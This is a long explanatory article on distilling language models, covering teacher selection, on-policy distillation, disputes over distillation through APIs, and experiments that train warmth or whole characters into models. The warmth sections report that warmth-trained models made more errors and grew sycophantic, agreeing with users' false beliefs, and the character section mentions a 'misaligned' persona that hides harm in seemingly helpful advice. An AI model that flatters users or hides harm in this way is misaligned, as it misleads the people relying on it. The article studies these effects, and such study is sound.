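| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen2 72B |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
| Phi-3 Small (7B) | Phi-3 Medium (14B) |

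Xu and colleagues call this the Larger Models' Paradox. The two best teachers overall were Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-72B, so small teachers aren't always better. Students also tended to do better with teachers from their own family. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, learned best from its own assistant version.

In a second test, they took 100,000 instructions from several other sources, some human-written, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Llama student on answers from seven teachers. These are six of the results:

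| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.20 | 13.1 | 16.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.09 | 13.7 | 14.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.93 | 12.4 | 13.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.50 | 10.6 | 12.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.52 | 8.3 | 8.91 |
| GPT-4 | 6.63 | 4.8 | 5.72 |

GPT-4 was not a worse model than Qwen2.5-7B, but its student scored less than half as much as Qwen2.5-7B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge marked it down for short answers, and the length correction gives a rough check on this. Without the correction, the student of Qwen2.5-72B won 21.01% of the AlpacaEval 2 comparisons and the student of GPT-4 won 5.70%, a gap of 15.3 points. The correction narrows the gap to 12.6 points. Either length explains only a small part of the difference, or the correction misses much of the effect of length. Longer answers may also contain more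 useful detail, and no statistical correction can cleanly separate that from a judge's preference for length.

### Predicting the best teacher

Training a student on each teacher's data is expensive, so Xu and colleagues looked for a score that could predict the results beforehand. They proposed the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward:

CAR = r / (1 + βL)

Here r is the average score a reward model gives the teacher's answers, and L is the student's average loss on those answers before it trains on them. The loss is high when the student assigns the answers low probability. The constant β sets the size of the penalty, and Xu and colleagues used 3.

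Suppose teacher A's answers have an average reward of 12 and a loss of 1.0, while teacher B's have a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.6. With β = 3, A scores 12/(1 + 3) = 3.0 and B scores 10/(1 + 1.8) = 3.6, so B ranks higher even though A's answers have a higher reward. If β were 0.5, A would win by 8.0 to 7.7. The formula also needs positive rewards, because with a negative r, a higher loss would raise the score toward zero.

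Across the five students, the formula's ranking of teachers had an average Spearman correlation of 0.889 with the actual ranking. The reward model alone reached 0.871. Xu and colleagues argue that rewards can't explain the paradox, because they rise with model size in almost every family. That seems right for the pairs in the first table, but when ranking all the teachers, the compatibility term adds little to the reward model.

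### Judges and their relatives

Using a judge from the same model family as the teacher could distort these comparisons. Judge models tend to rate their own writing highly, so GPT-4 may also give higher scores to a student that copies GPT-4's phrasing. Researchers sometimes call this preference leakage.

To test whether a judge favors students trained on its own outputs, an experimenter can have each teacher model judge both students. Suppose a student of model A wins 58% of its comparisons with a student of model B when A is the judge, but only 46% when B is the judge. The answers are the same in both cases, so the 12-point difference comes from the judges. An experimenter who used only A as the judge would miss this difference and might conclude that A was the better teacher.

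In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the judges were GPT models, so a bias toward related models should have helped the student taught by GPT-4. That student came last, so the bias was either weak or outweighed by other factors. The bias also can't explain the advantage of learning from a teacher in the same model family, since none of the five students is a GPT model.

The compatibility formula is more exposed to this problem because its reward model is built on Gemma 2 27B, and Gemma models were among the best teachers. The GPT judges also rated students of Gemma models highly, so family favouritism probably does not explain all of the Gemma teachers' success, but a reward model from an unrelated family would be a better test.

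### Teachers that write out their reasoning

Maths and programming tests avoid most of these problems, because a program can check the answer and has no preference for long or familiar prose. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 maths problems and trained five base models on each set of solutions. They repeated the whole procedure three times and averaged the results. The figures below are average accuracy on four maths tests:

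| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-4B student | Qwen2.5-3B student | Llama 3.1 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 55.8 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 47.9 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 61.9 | 33.3 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 61.2 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 22.8 |

A teacher with 4 billion parameters did as well as or better than one with 671 billion. Magistral-Small was much weaker at maths than GPT-OSS-120B but produced better students. Across the 11 teachers, a teacher's own score had an average correlation of only 0.23 with its students' scores, and its size had almost no correlation with them.

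Guha and colleagues found something similar when they compared QwQ-32B with DeepSeek-R1 as teachers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8 to 23 points higher on three of their benchmarks, but students trained on QwQ-32B's solutions outscored those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, by an average of 1.9 points for coding problems and 2.6 points for maths problems.

The student's loss on reasoning data is a poor guide to how much it will gain from training on that data. For Qwen2.5-7B, Magistral-Small's solutions had the lowest average loss, at 0.55 per token, and led to a score of 47.6. Solutions from Qwen3-8B had a loss of 0.65 and led to 52.0, while those from GPT-OSS-20B had a loss of 1.36 and led to 42.7. The student may learn little from text it already finds likely, and very unlikely text may be too unfamiliar to learn from.

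To find text between these extremes, Yang and colleagues divide each solution's total rank by its total surprisal:

RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

The ratio divides a token's rank by its surprisal, and lower is better. Rank is the token's place in the student's list of likely next tokens. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the student assigned to the token before training. A first-ranked token with a probability of 0.9 has a ratio of 1/0.105, or 9.5. A third-ranked token with a probability of 0.1 has a ratio of 3/2.30, or 1.3. An 80th-ranked token with a probability of 0.001 has a ratio of 80/6.91, or 11.6. The formula therefore favours tokens that the student is unlikely to write but still ranks near the top of its list.

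This ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 with the students' results, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone. Lowering the cap on rank from 100 to 50 reduced the ratio's correlation to 0.70. When Yang and colleagues used the ratio to pick one of 33 solutions to each problem, Qwen3-14B scored 78.6, compared with 70.2 when solutions were picked at random.

How much the choice of teacher matters also depends on the task. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares two teachers with 8 billion parameters, only one of which writes out its reasoning. The reasoning model wrote much better summaries, scoring 88.6 on a checklist against the other's 68.8. Its 0.6-billion-parameter students also summarized better than the untuned model, while the other teacher's students did not. On classification, the two teachers scored nearly the same, as did their students. The test had only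 93 items, so small differences are weak evidence.

Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers on agent tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the benchmarks itself but was by far the worst teacher. Its students averaged 11.9%, while students of GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 all averaged 18% to 19%. OpenAI doesn't release the model's full reasoning, which may partly explain the gap. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a closed model's output is very hard to train on without the reasoning. Codex may also work too efficiently to be a good example. Raoof and colleagues got better students by dropping records with fewer than five turns, even with the total number of training tokens held constant.

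### When the stronger teacher wins

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) re-examine the "capacity gap", the idea that a small student can't learn well from a much stronger teacher. They argue that some earlier experiments make strong teachers look worse than they are.

The first experiment repeated an earlier comparison that had tested students only after training, and added scores from before training. The students were Qwen2.5 assistants with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which were already good at maths. In most cases, training on the worked maths solutions made them worse, so the earlier comparison had mostly measured which teacher did less damage. Guha and colleagues, by contrast, started from a model in the same series and got very large gains, but with far more data.

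The earlier comparison also kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This helps isolate the quality of the explanations, but it removes one of a strong teacher's main advantages, its ability to solve more problems, including harder ones.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then trained students on each teacher's full set of correct answers, using 15 reasoning tasks where teachers outscored students by more than 30 points on average, and this training usually helped. They found signs of a capacity gap in 8 of the 11 tasks where students consistently improved when they compared teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, but in only 2 of 10 when they compared teachers with short and long explanations. If one teacher was much better at a task than the other, as with sorting words, its students did at least as well as the other's. Most of this benefit came from having more correct examples rather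 than better explanations. The task counts are approximate because most experiments were run only once, on small test sets.

This can be reconciled with the results for reasoning teachers. Yang and colleagues gave each student 5,000 solutions regardless of the teacher, so a stronger teacher couldn't supply more of them. The stronger teachers were also close together at the top of the range, many scoring between 82 and 92. When teachers are that close, how they write can easily matter more than their accuracy.

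Better training can also improve a teacher of a given size. *Ministral 3* (2026) compared two versions of Mistral Medium 3 as teachers for supervised fine-tuning, and the version also trained on human preferences was always substantially better. However, in the earlier stage of training on raw text, the smaller Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher than Mistral Medium 3.

A single average can also hide losses. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-14B wrote chemistry data for Qwen3-8B. The student gained 6.5 points on its training task, but lost 3.9 points on other tests in the same domain and 5.0 points on tests outside it.

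### Grading the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the teacher instead grades text that the student wrote. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Training on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only whether you won. On-policy distillation is like playing with a coach who grades every move you make.

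For each token the student generates, let p be the probability the student gave it and q the probability the teacher gives it in the same position. The penalty is log p − log q, so it is large when p is high and q is low.

Suppose a student works out 5 + 2 × 3 by adding 5 and 2, then multiplying 7 by 3 to get 21. The student gives adding first a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, so the penalty at that step is ln 60, or about 4.1. Once the student has written "7 × 3 =", both models give "21" a high probability. If those probabilities are 0.98 and 0.99, the penalty is almost zero. Training therefore corrects the order of operations and barely changes the multiplication, whereas reinforcement learning would only have marked the whole attempt as wrong.

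Averaged over the student's own text, this penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to teacher, the reverse of the direction in ordinary distillation. The teacher in the earlier example begins its answer with "Paris" 70% of the time, "The" 29% and "Lyon" 1%. A student that always writes "Paris" has a reverse divergence of only ln(1/0.7), or 0.36, but its divergence in the ordinary direction is infinite because it gives no probability to "The". On-policy distillation thus penalizes a student heavily for writing things the teacher wouldn't, but only mildly for dropping some of the teacher's alternatives.

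The teacher only has to score existing text, which takes much less computation than writing it. But the student has to keep writing new attempts as it changes, whereas a fixed dataset can be reused for any number of students. In large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model also has to write its own attempts, writing them takes most of the computation, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a 2026 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects.

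A teacher's style of reasoning can affect how much a student learns, even when accuracy is held nearly constant. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) adds a teacher's token-by-token preferences to reinforcement learning, and compares two versions of Qwen3-8B as teachers, one of which had extra training to keep its reasoning short. The teachers were almost equally accurate, at 58.98% and 58.92%, but the ordinary teacher's student reached 58.96%, while the concise teacher's student reached only 56.88%. A smaller model may need to write out steps that a better one can skip, and training with a concise teacher's preferences penalises those steps.

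### Can a model be distilled through an API?

Companies that sell access to closed models through an API generally don't provide token probabilities, so Interconnects calls distillation in the narrower sense impossible through an API. Distillation in the broader sense, which LawAI describes as today's usage, can be done through an API. Much of the public argument in 2026 was really about how much that kind of distillation helps.

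In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic argued that competitors can use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them.

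Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much. For the other two, he estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data had about 20 billion, so that much data could meaningfully improve a model. He still doubted that it was crucial, partly because output from a new teacher sometimes makes a student worse. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he also objected to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it could discredit a technique that researchers and companies use legitimately.

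*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, published in June, goes further and argues that Chinese companies use distilled text mainly to give a model some initial reasoning ability, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Without American models, these companies could pay Chinese experts to write the examples, or have a model generate many attempts and train on the best. The technology analyst Ben Thompson disagreed, arguing that distillation was becoming more important and was now happening during reinforcement learning. Lambert replied that using the strongest closed models this way would be too expensive, and that models are unreliable graders.

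The experiments by Raoof and colleagues offer some evidence on the value of a first foothold. They trained Qwen3-8B with and without a teacher's examples before reinforcement learning, and measured its average score on three agent benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.6% |
| Teacher's examples only | 15.1% |
| Teacher's examples, then reinforcement learning | 21.7% |

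Reinforcement learning alone achieved almost nothing, probably because the model succeeded too rarely to learn much. The teacher's examples contributed more than the reinforcement learning that followed. A large company would start from a much stronger model and run reinforcement learning for far longer, so their relative contributions could be very different.

The teacher in this experiment was GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, so the student made its initial gains without a closed American one. Lambert thinks closed models help most when a developer enters a field where they are far ahead of open ones, and gives a physics benchmark as an example. A developer might have no good open teacher in such a field.

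## Experiments that change only the tone of the answers

Two teacher models answering the same question usually differ in content as well as tone, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tone. Rewriting one set of answers in a different tone comes closer to isolating it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as the final version of their 2025 preprint.

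### Five models trained to sound warmer

The researchers started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. They removed sexual and other unsuitable material, then used simple word patterns to sort the rest into refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical questions, requests for advice, and everything else. They sampled equally from these six groups and kept the refusals so that the students wouldn't learn to answer harmful requests. This gave 1,617 conversations containing the 3,667 answers that GPT-4o rewrote.

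The rewriting prompt instructed GPT-4o to keep the facts and be reassuring. It also included instructions to use an informal voice and the word "we", add little length, leave code and equations alone, and avoid emojis.

The students were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, which were all already assistants. To measure warmth, the researchers used GPT-2 to calculate how much more likely an answer was after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the students after two passes.

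The tests contained 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), plus 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text and GPT-4o marked the answers. An answer counted as correct if any part of it matched the right one, so padding in a warm answer did not lower its score.

Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The plain average of these increases is 6.8 points, and the estimated increase was 7.43 points in a regression that allowed for differences between tasks and models. The original models erred on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task, so the average relative increase was about 60%.

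Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks to the questions. The warm models did 11.9 points worse than the original models when the user expressed sadness, but only 5.2 points worse when the user expressed admiration for the model. The researchers also tested sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user believes, by adding a wrong answer that the user claimed to favour ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."). The gap on these questions was 11 points, or 12.1 if the user was also emotional. The warm models were already about 7 points worse on plain questions, so sadness and false beliefs each added only about 4 points.

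### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues give the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions. The range fits particular models in particular conditions. The preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues breaks the results down by model, and these are some of the increases in error, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
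|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Only about a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition (18 conditions per model) reached 10 points, and most of those were for Mistral-Small or Qwen. The average for sad users was 11.9 points, but sadness greatly widened the gap for three models and narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, so the average is a poor guide to how warmth training would affect any one model.

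The press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) restates the abstract's range as "10 to 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a relative increase rather than an increase in percentage points. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 17.4%, the increase is 7.4 percentage points, but the model makes 74% more mistakes. For a typical increase, the abstract's range in points is therefore too high and the press release's relative range is too low.

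### Four controls

Because fine-tuning can damage more than a model's tone, Ibrahim and colleagues first checked whether the warm models had lost general ability. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The other four models therefore probably kept their knowledge but used it differently in free text. In an example from Rocher and colleagues, an original model was asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic, and it said yes and called the evidence overwhelming, while the warm model replied that opinions differ.

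Answer length was the second possible cause, because warm answers averaged 734 characters and the originals 877. Error rates were 0.32 points lower for every 100 additional characters, so adjusting for length reduced the 7.43-point increase only to 6.99. The adjustment is a little too small because the 734 characters include some reassurance, so the informative part of a warm answer is even shorter.

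The third control was "cold" rewriting. GPT-4o rewrote the same answers to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the original models to 13 points better, and they had lower error rates than the warm models throughout. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. This is good evidence that the conversations and the training procedure alone didn't cause the errors, at least in larger models, since Llama 8B and Mistral-Small had no cold versions.

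Finally, the researchers put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of training on warm answers. The effects were smaller and less consistent, though errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B when users stated false beliefs. On plain questions, the prompt raised Llama 70B's accuracy by an average of 4.4 points.

Differences in refusals are another possible cause. The preprint's error rates for three of the four tests exclude refusals, and the original Llama 70B refused 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts while the warm version refused 50. If the original model mostly refused hard questions, the warm version's error rate would be higher because it attempted them. But even if it got all 583 extra answers wrong, its MedQA error rate would rise by only about 4 points. GPT-4o's refusals on that test hardly changed (from 40 to 35), so refusals can't explain the general pattern.

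### Did the rewrites keep the content?

The experiment isolates tone only if GPT-4o left the substance of the answers unchanged. Suppose a user claims that antibiotics cure flu, and the original answer begins "No, antibiotics don't work on viruses." A warm rewrite might say "I completely understand wanting to feel better fast! Antibiotics are really meant for bacteria, so let's look at what could help." The rewrite is accurate, but it no longer directly contradicts the user. Fine-tuning a student model on many such answers would also train it not to contradict people.

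Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen warm rewrites with the originals. Even if none of the 50 altered the answer, as many as 6% of the rewrites in the full set, or over 200, could plausibly have done so.

The cold answers provide better evidence. According to the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues, GPT-4o made them by removing the warmth from the warm answers rather than by rewriting the originals. Any correction lost in the warm rewrite should therefore also be missing from the cold one. The cold models didn't get worse, so lost corrections were probably not the main problem. This doesn't rule out harmful additions, however. The warm prompt instructed GPT-4o to validate users' feelings and the cold prompt instructed it to remove such validation, so the cold rewrite would have removed any agreement that the warm rewrite had added.

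The system-prompt results also suggest that the rewrites weren't the only cause, since Qwen made more errors without any rewritten answers. But the prompt still included the instruction to validate feelings, so it didn't test tone alone either.

Other studies of rewriting suggest that a "warm" rewrite may differ from its original in ways unrelated to warmth. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models significantly changed the meaning of human essays even when told to make only grammar edits. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models revised 300 personal narratives. When the prompt asked only for a general improvement, all 13 measured features of the language shifted, each in the same direction for all three models. For instance, the texts became less first-person.

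Doan and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they restyled finished assistant answers for PersonaFactory. An LLM judge found that 96.9% of the answers kept their content. If GPT-4o did equally well in the warmth experiment, it would have changed the content of about 110 of the 3,667 answers. But Doan and colleagues explicitly told their model never to agree with a false premise, and a judge could easily miss a softened "no".

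### A replication that leaves some answers alone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that Ibrahim and colleagues left out the most obvious control, which is to train on the original answers with no rewriting at all. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's answers as they were and another used warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models, the scores changed by this many points:

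| Test | Original answers | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the warm rewrites did no more damage than training on the original answers. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch between training on long conversations and testing on single questions. The age of the data may also matter, since an early version of ChatGPT wrote the answers and newer student models were probably learning from a weaker teacher.

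This is a serious objection for small models, but it doesn't explain why the larger models in the *Nature* paper got worse with warm answers and not with cold ones. The two experiments also measured different things. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found little harm on a multiple-choice test, MMLU. If warmth mainly affects how a model words a free answer, multiple-choice tests will miss most of the effect.

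The sycophancy test in the replication asked about matters of opinion, such as politics and philosophy. It had little room to show an increase in sycophancy, because the untrained models already chose the answer that matched the user's view about 94% to 96% of the time.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues partly supports both sides. They took 4,803 prompts resembling the test tasks and had GPT-4o write new answers, either all warm or in a tone suited to the task, such as direct for maths and firm for users seeking agreement. With the warm answers, scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA stayed within 3 points of the original models'. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. The task-specific tones led to smaller losses for Llama and DeepSeek and a 20-point gain for Qwen.

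This fits the idea that warmth training leaves a model's knowledge intact but makes it give in more easily. But the evidence is weak. The MASK test had only 125 items, and Qwen's honesty had risen by 34 points after training on the warm ShareGPT answers. The firm answers also taught disagreement directly, so they differed in content as much as in tone.

The effect of sadness didn't clearly reappear either. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions, TriviaQA scores fell by 4 points for the original Llama and 5 for the warm one, and by 4 points for the original DeepSeek and 1 for the warm one. These figures combine all four emotions, so they could hide a larger effect of sadness alone.

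Prompting gave mixed results here as well. With the warmth prompt from the *Nature* experiment, GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, while Llama 8B's score on GSM8K rose from 39.0% to 64.6%. The drop on TriviaQA may partly reflect the exact-match scoring.

### PersonaFactory's three versions of the answers

The warmth experiments used the same manner with every user. Doan and colleagues tested what a student learns when the manner of the answers varies with the user. The three versions of their training data had the same user messages, already restyled with user personas, and differed only in the answers. The teacher wrote new answers with no persona, with the user's persona, or with the user's persona and one of the 12 answering styles for the assistant.

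Doan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, a Swiss base model, on 100,000 conversations of each kind. They then tested the students on 300 new requests, each reworded in the voices of 12 imagined users. In this table, the "match" columns are correlations between a feature of the user's message and the same feature of the answer:

| Student | Persona used for the answers | Median words | Answers with headers | Formality match | Emoji match |
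|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 497 | 71.5% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Llama | User | 195 | 12.9% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Llama | User and assistant | 210 | 8.2% | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Apertus | None | 666 | 75.1% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Apertus | User | 293 | 10.2% | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Apertus | User and assistant | 299 | 7.4% | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The clearest effect is on length. Without a persona, the student models learned the teacher's style of long answers with headers. Using the user's persona more than halved the length and removed most of the headers. It also made each student model's style vary more between users.

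Surprisingly, the students matched the user's formality best when the teacher was given no persona. The teacher still received the user's messages, and it evidently adjusted its formality to them without instructions to do so. Adding an assistant persona improved the match in emoji use and, for Llama, in length.

An LLM judge also picked which answer's presentation better suited the user. Students trained with the user's persona won 57.0% of comparisons against those trained without one for Llama, and 66.3% for Apertus. Correcting for length lowered these figures to 48.8% and 52.1%, so most of the preference was for shorter answers. Doan and colleagues warn that the correction is unreliable here because the two sets of answers differed so much in length. Adding the assistant persona brought no further gain. Students trained with both personas won 48.1% of comparisons against the user-persona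 students for Llama, and 42.0% for Apertus.

These differences come from content as well as tone, because the teacher wrote each answer from scratch. In a check on 1,000 conversations, two answers written without a persona had the same content 59.6% of the time. When one of the two was written with the user's persona, that fell to 36.9%. Random variation therefore explains some of the change in content, but the persona added a good deal more, which is expected since it also halves the length of the answers.

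This comparison also did not measure accuracy. In a follow-up, Doan and colleagues trained a newer Apertus model on either the released PersonaFactory conversations or the original ones. The model trained on PersonaFactory scored 3.1 points lower on GSM8K and about the same or slightly higher on four other benchmarks. The two datasets differed on both sides of the conversation, so the follow-up can't show the effect of the new answers alone.

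Restyling finished answers would have made the training experiment cleaner, but it produces a weaker style. A judge recognised the intended style in 67.1% of restyled answers, compared with 75.7% of answers that the teacher wrote in that style from the start.

### Separating tone from content

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) score advice on two scales in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. One runs from challenging to soothing, and the other measures whether the advice supports a realistic view and the person's own judgement. Comforting advice can score high or low on the second scale. A rewrite that changed only the tone would move an answer along the first.

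An experiment could vary the two separately with four versions of the same dataset. One model would rewrite all four, so that any general effect of rewriting was the same in each. The error rates below are invented to show how the comparison works:

| | Corrections and caveats kept | Corrections and caveats softened |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 20% | 27% |
| Warm tone | 21% | 28% |

With these results, softening the content would raise the error rate by 7 points and warmth would raise it by 1 point. If the warm version with its corrections intact had an error rate of 27% instead, warmth would be harmful even with the content unchanged. One possible cause, suggested by Ibrahim and colleagues, is that warm people in human writing tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns to sound like them also learns to avoid contradiction. They propose training on examples of warm but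 honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might provide. A fifth version trained on the original answers would show how much harm came from fine-tuning on those conversations at all.

The main difficulty is making sure the rewrites keep the corrections. A random sample of 50 answers may contain very few, so the experimenters would need to find every original answer that contains a correction, warning or refusal and check that the rewrite states it just as clearly. They would also need to look for agreement and reassurance that the originals lacked. Some of that reassurance will be hard to classify. "I'm sorry you're going through this" changes no medical fact, but "there's nothing to worry about" is a claim about risk, and the experimenters would have to decide before the rewriting begins whether a warm answer may include it.

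## Experiments that train a whole character into a model

A whole character is a set of traits, values and habits, rather than a single trait such as warmth, and it should show even in answers to questions unlike any in the training data. A developer may want the student to have one character by default, or to play whatever character a user requests. A model can do one well and the other badly, so the two need different tests.

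### Claude's training on its own answers

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) is one of the few public descriptions of how a large company gives a model a default character. Anthropic's researchers began with a list of traits written in the first person. One trait was looking at things from many perspectives while still disagreeing with views that are unethical, extreme or factually wrong. Another combined warmth towards users with a reminder that an AI can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them.

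Claude then wrote messages relevant to a trait that people might send, such as questions about values or about Claude itself. With the traits in its prompt, it wrote several answers to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the character. Anthropic trained a preference model on these rankings to score in-character answers higher, then used that model to train Claude.

People didn't write or rate any of the answers, though researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. Claude produced the data it was trained on, as GPT-3 did in Self-Instruct. Anthropic gave no measurements of the result, but thought the character training might be part of the reason many people found Claude 3 more engaging than earlier models.

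### Eleven written characters

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built the first open version of the method and released the data, code and models. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 assistant personas. The humorous assistant, for example, is comfortable joking about its own imperfections. Others are sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic or over-apologetic. Three are more about values: a "loving" assistant, a "flourishing" one that puts the good of humanity first and tells hard truths, and a "misaligned" one that hides harm in seemingly helpful advice.

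The students were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all of which were already assistants. The teacher, a stronger open model called GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of general questions and new ones written for each constitution, with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answered the same questions without the constitution. The teacher's in-character answer was always labeled as preferred and the student's plain answer as rejected, so nobody had to compare the two.

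### How DPO learns from pairs of answers

Maiya and colleagues trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues had published in May 2023. DPO trains the model directly on a fixed set of pairs, so it doesn't need a separate preference model. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that people took until about autumn 2023 to find the data and settings that made it work.

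Let A be the in-character answer and B the plain one. The student gives them probabilities p(A) and p(B), and before training it gave them p₀(A) and p₀(B). The loss for the pair is

margin = ln[p(A)/p₀(A)] − ln[p(B)/p₀(B)]

loss = −ln σ(β × margin)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin is how much more training has raised A than B. β, which Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how large the margin must be before the loss levels off. When training starts, the margin is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

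Suppose ln p₀(A) is −150 and ln p₀(B) is −50. If training moves them to −140 and −60, the margin is 20 and the loss falls to −ln σ(2), or about 0.13. The loss now pushes the student only weakly to change further, yet the plain answer is still e^80 times as probable as the in-character one. DPO rewards movement away from the starting point, and the student may start out strongly favoring the plain answer.

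The loss would be the same if the two figures moved to −155 and −75. Both answers would then be less probable, and the lost probability would go to other text, which could be worse than either. Maiya and colleagues reduced this risk by adding a tenth of the ordinary SFT loss on the in-character answers. They also added a penalty for moving far from the original model's probabilities.

### Training on self-descriptions and self-conversations

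After DPO, the student wrote material for a second stage of training. It wrote 1,000 responses to each of ten prompts about itself, one of which asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography. The relaxed version of Llama said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. The student also wrote 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both sides. In one, two sarcastic Llamas discussed watching paint dry in great detail.

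Maiya and colleagues then used SFT to train the student on all 12,000 texts. This stage is also a form of prompt distillation, with the constitution as the prompt. They wanted the student to learn details of the character that the short constitution left out. The conversations were much more varied than the self-descriptions, which improved the quality of the student's later output.

### Which traits does the model choose?

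Maiya and colleagues measured a model's personality by which traits it chose to express, because a model's description of its own personality is a poor guide to how it behaves. They gave the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming it. The model then answered an ordinary user's question, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. After 25,000 of these comparisons, the researchers gave each trait an Elo score, the rating used in chess. A trait rated 200 points above another should be chosen over it about 76% of the time.

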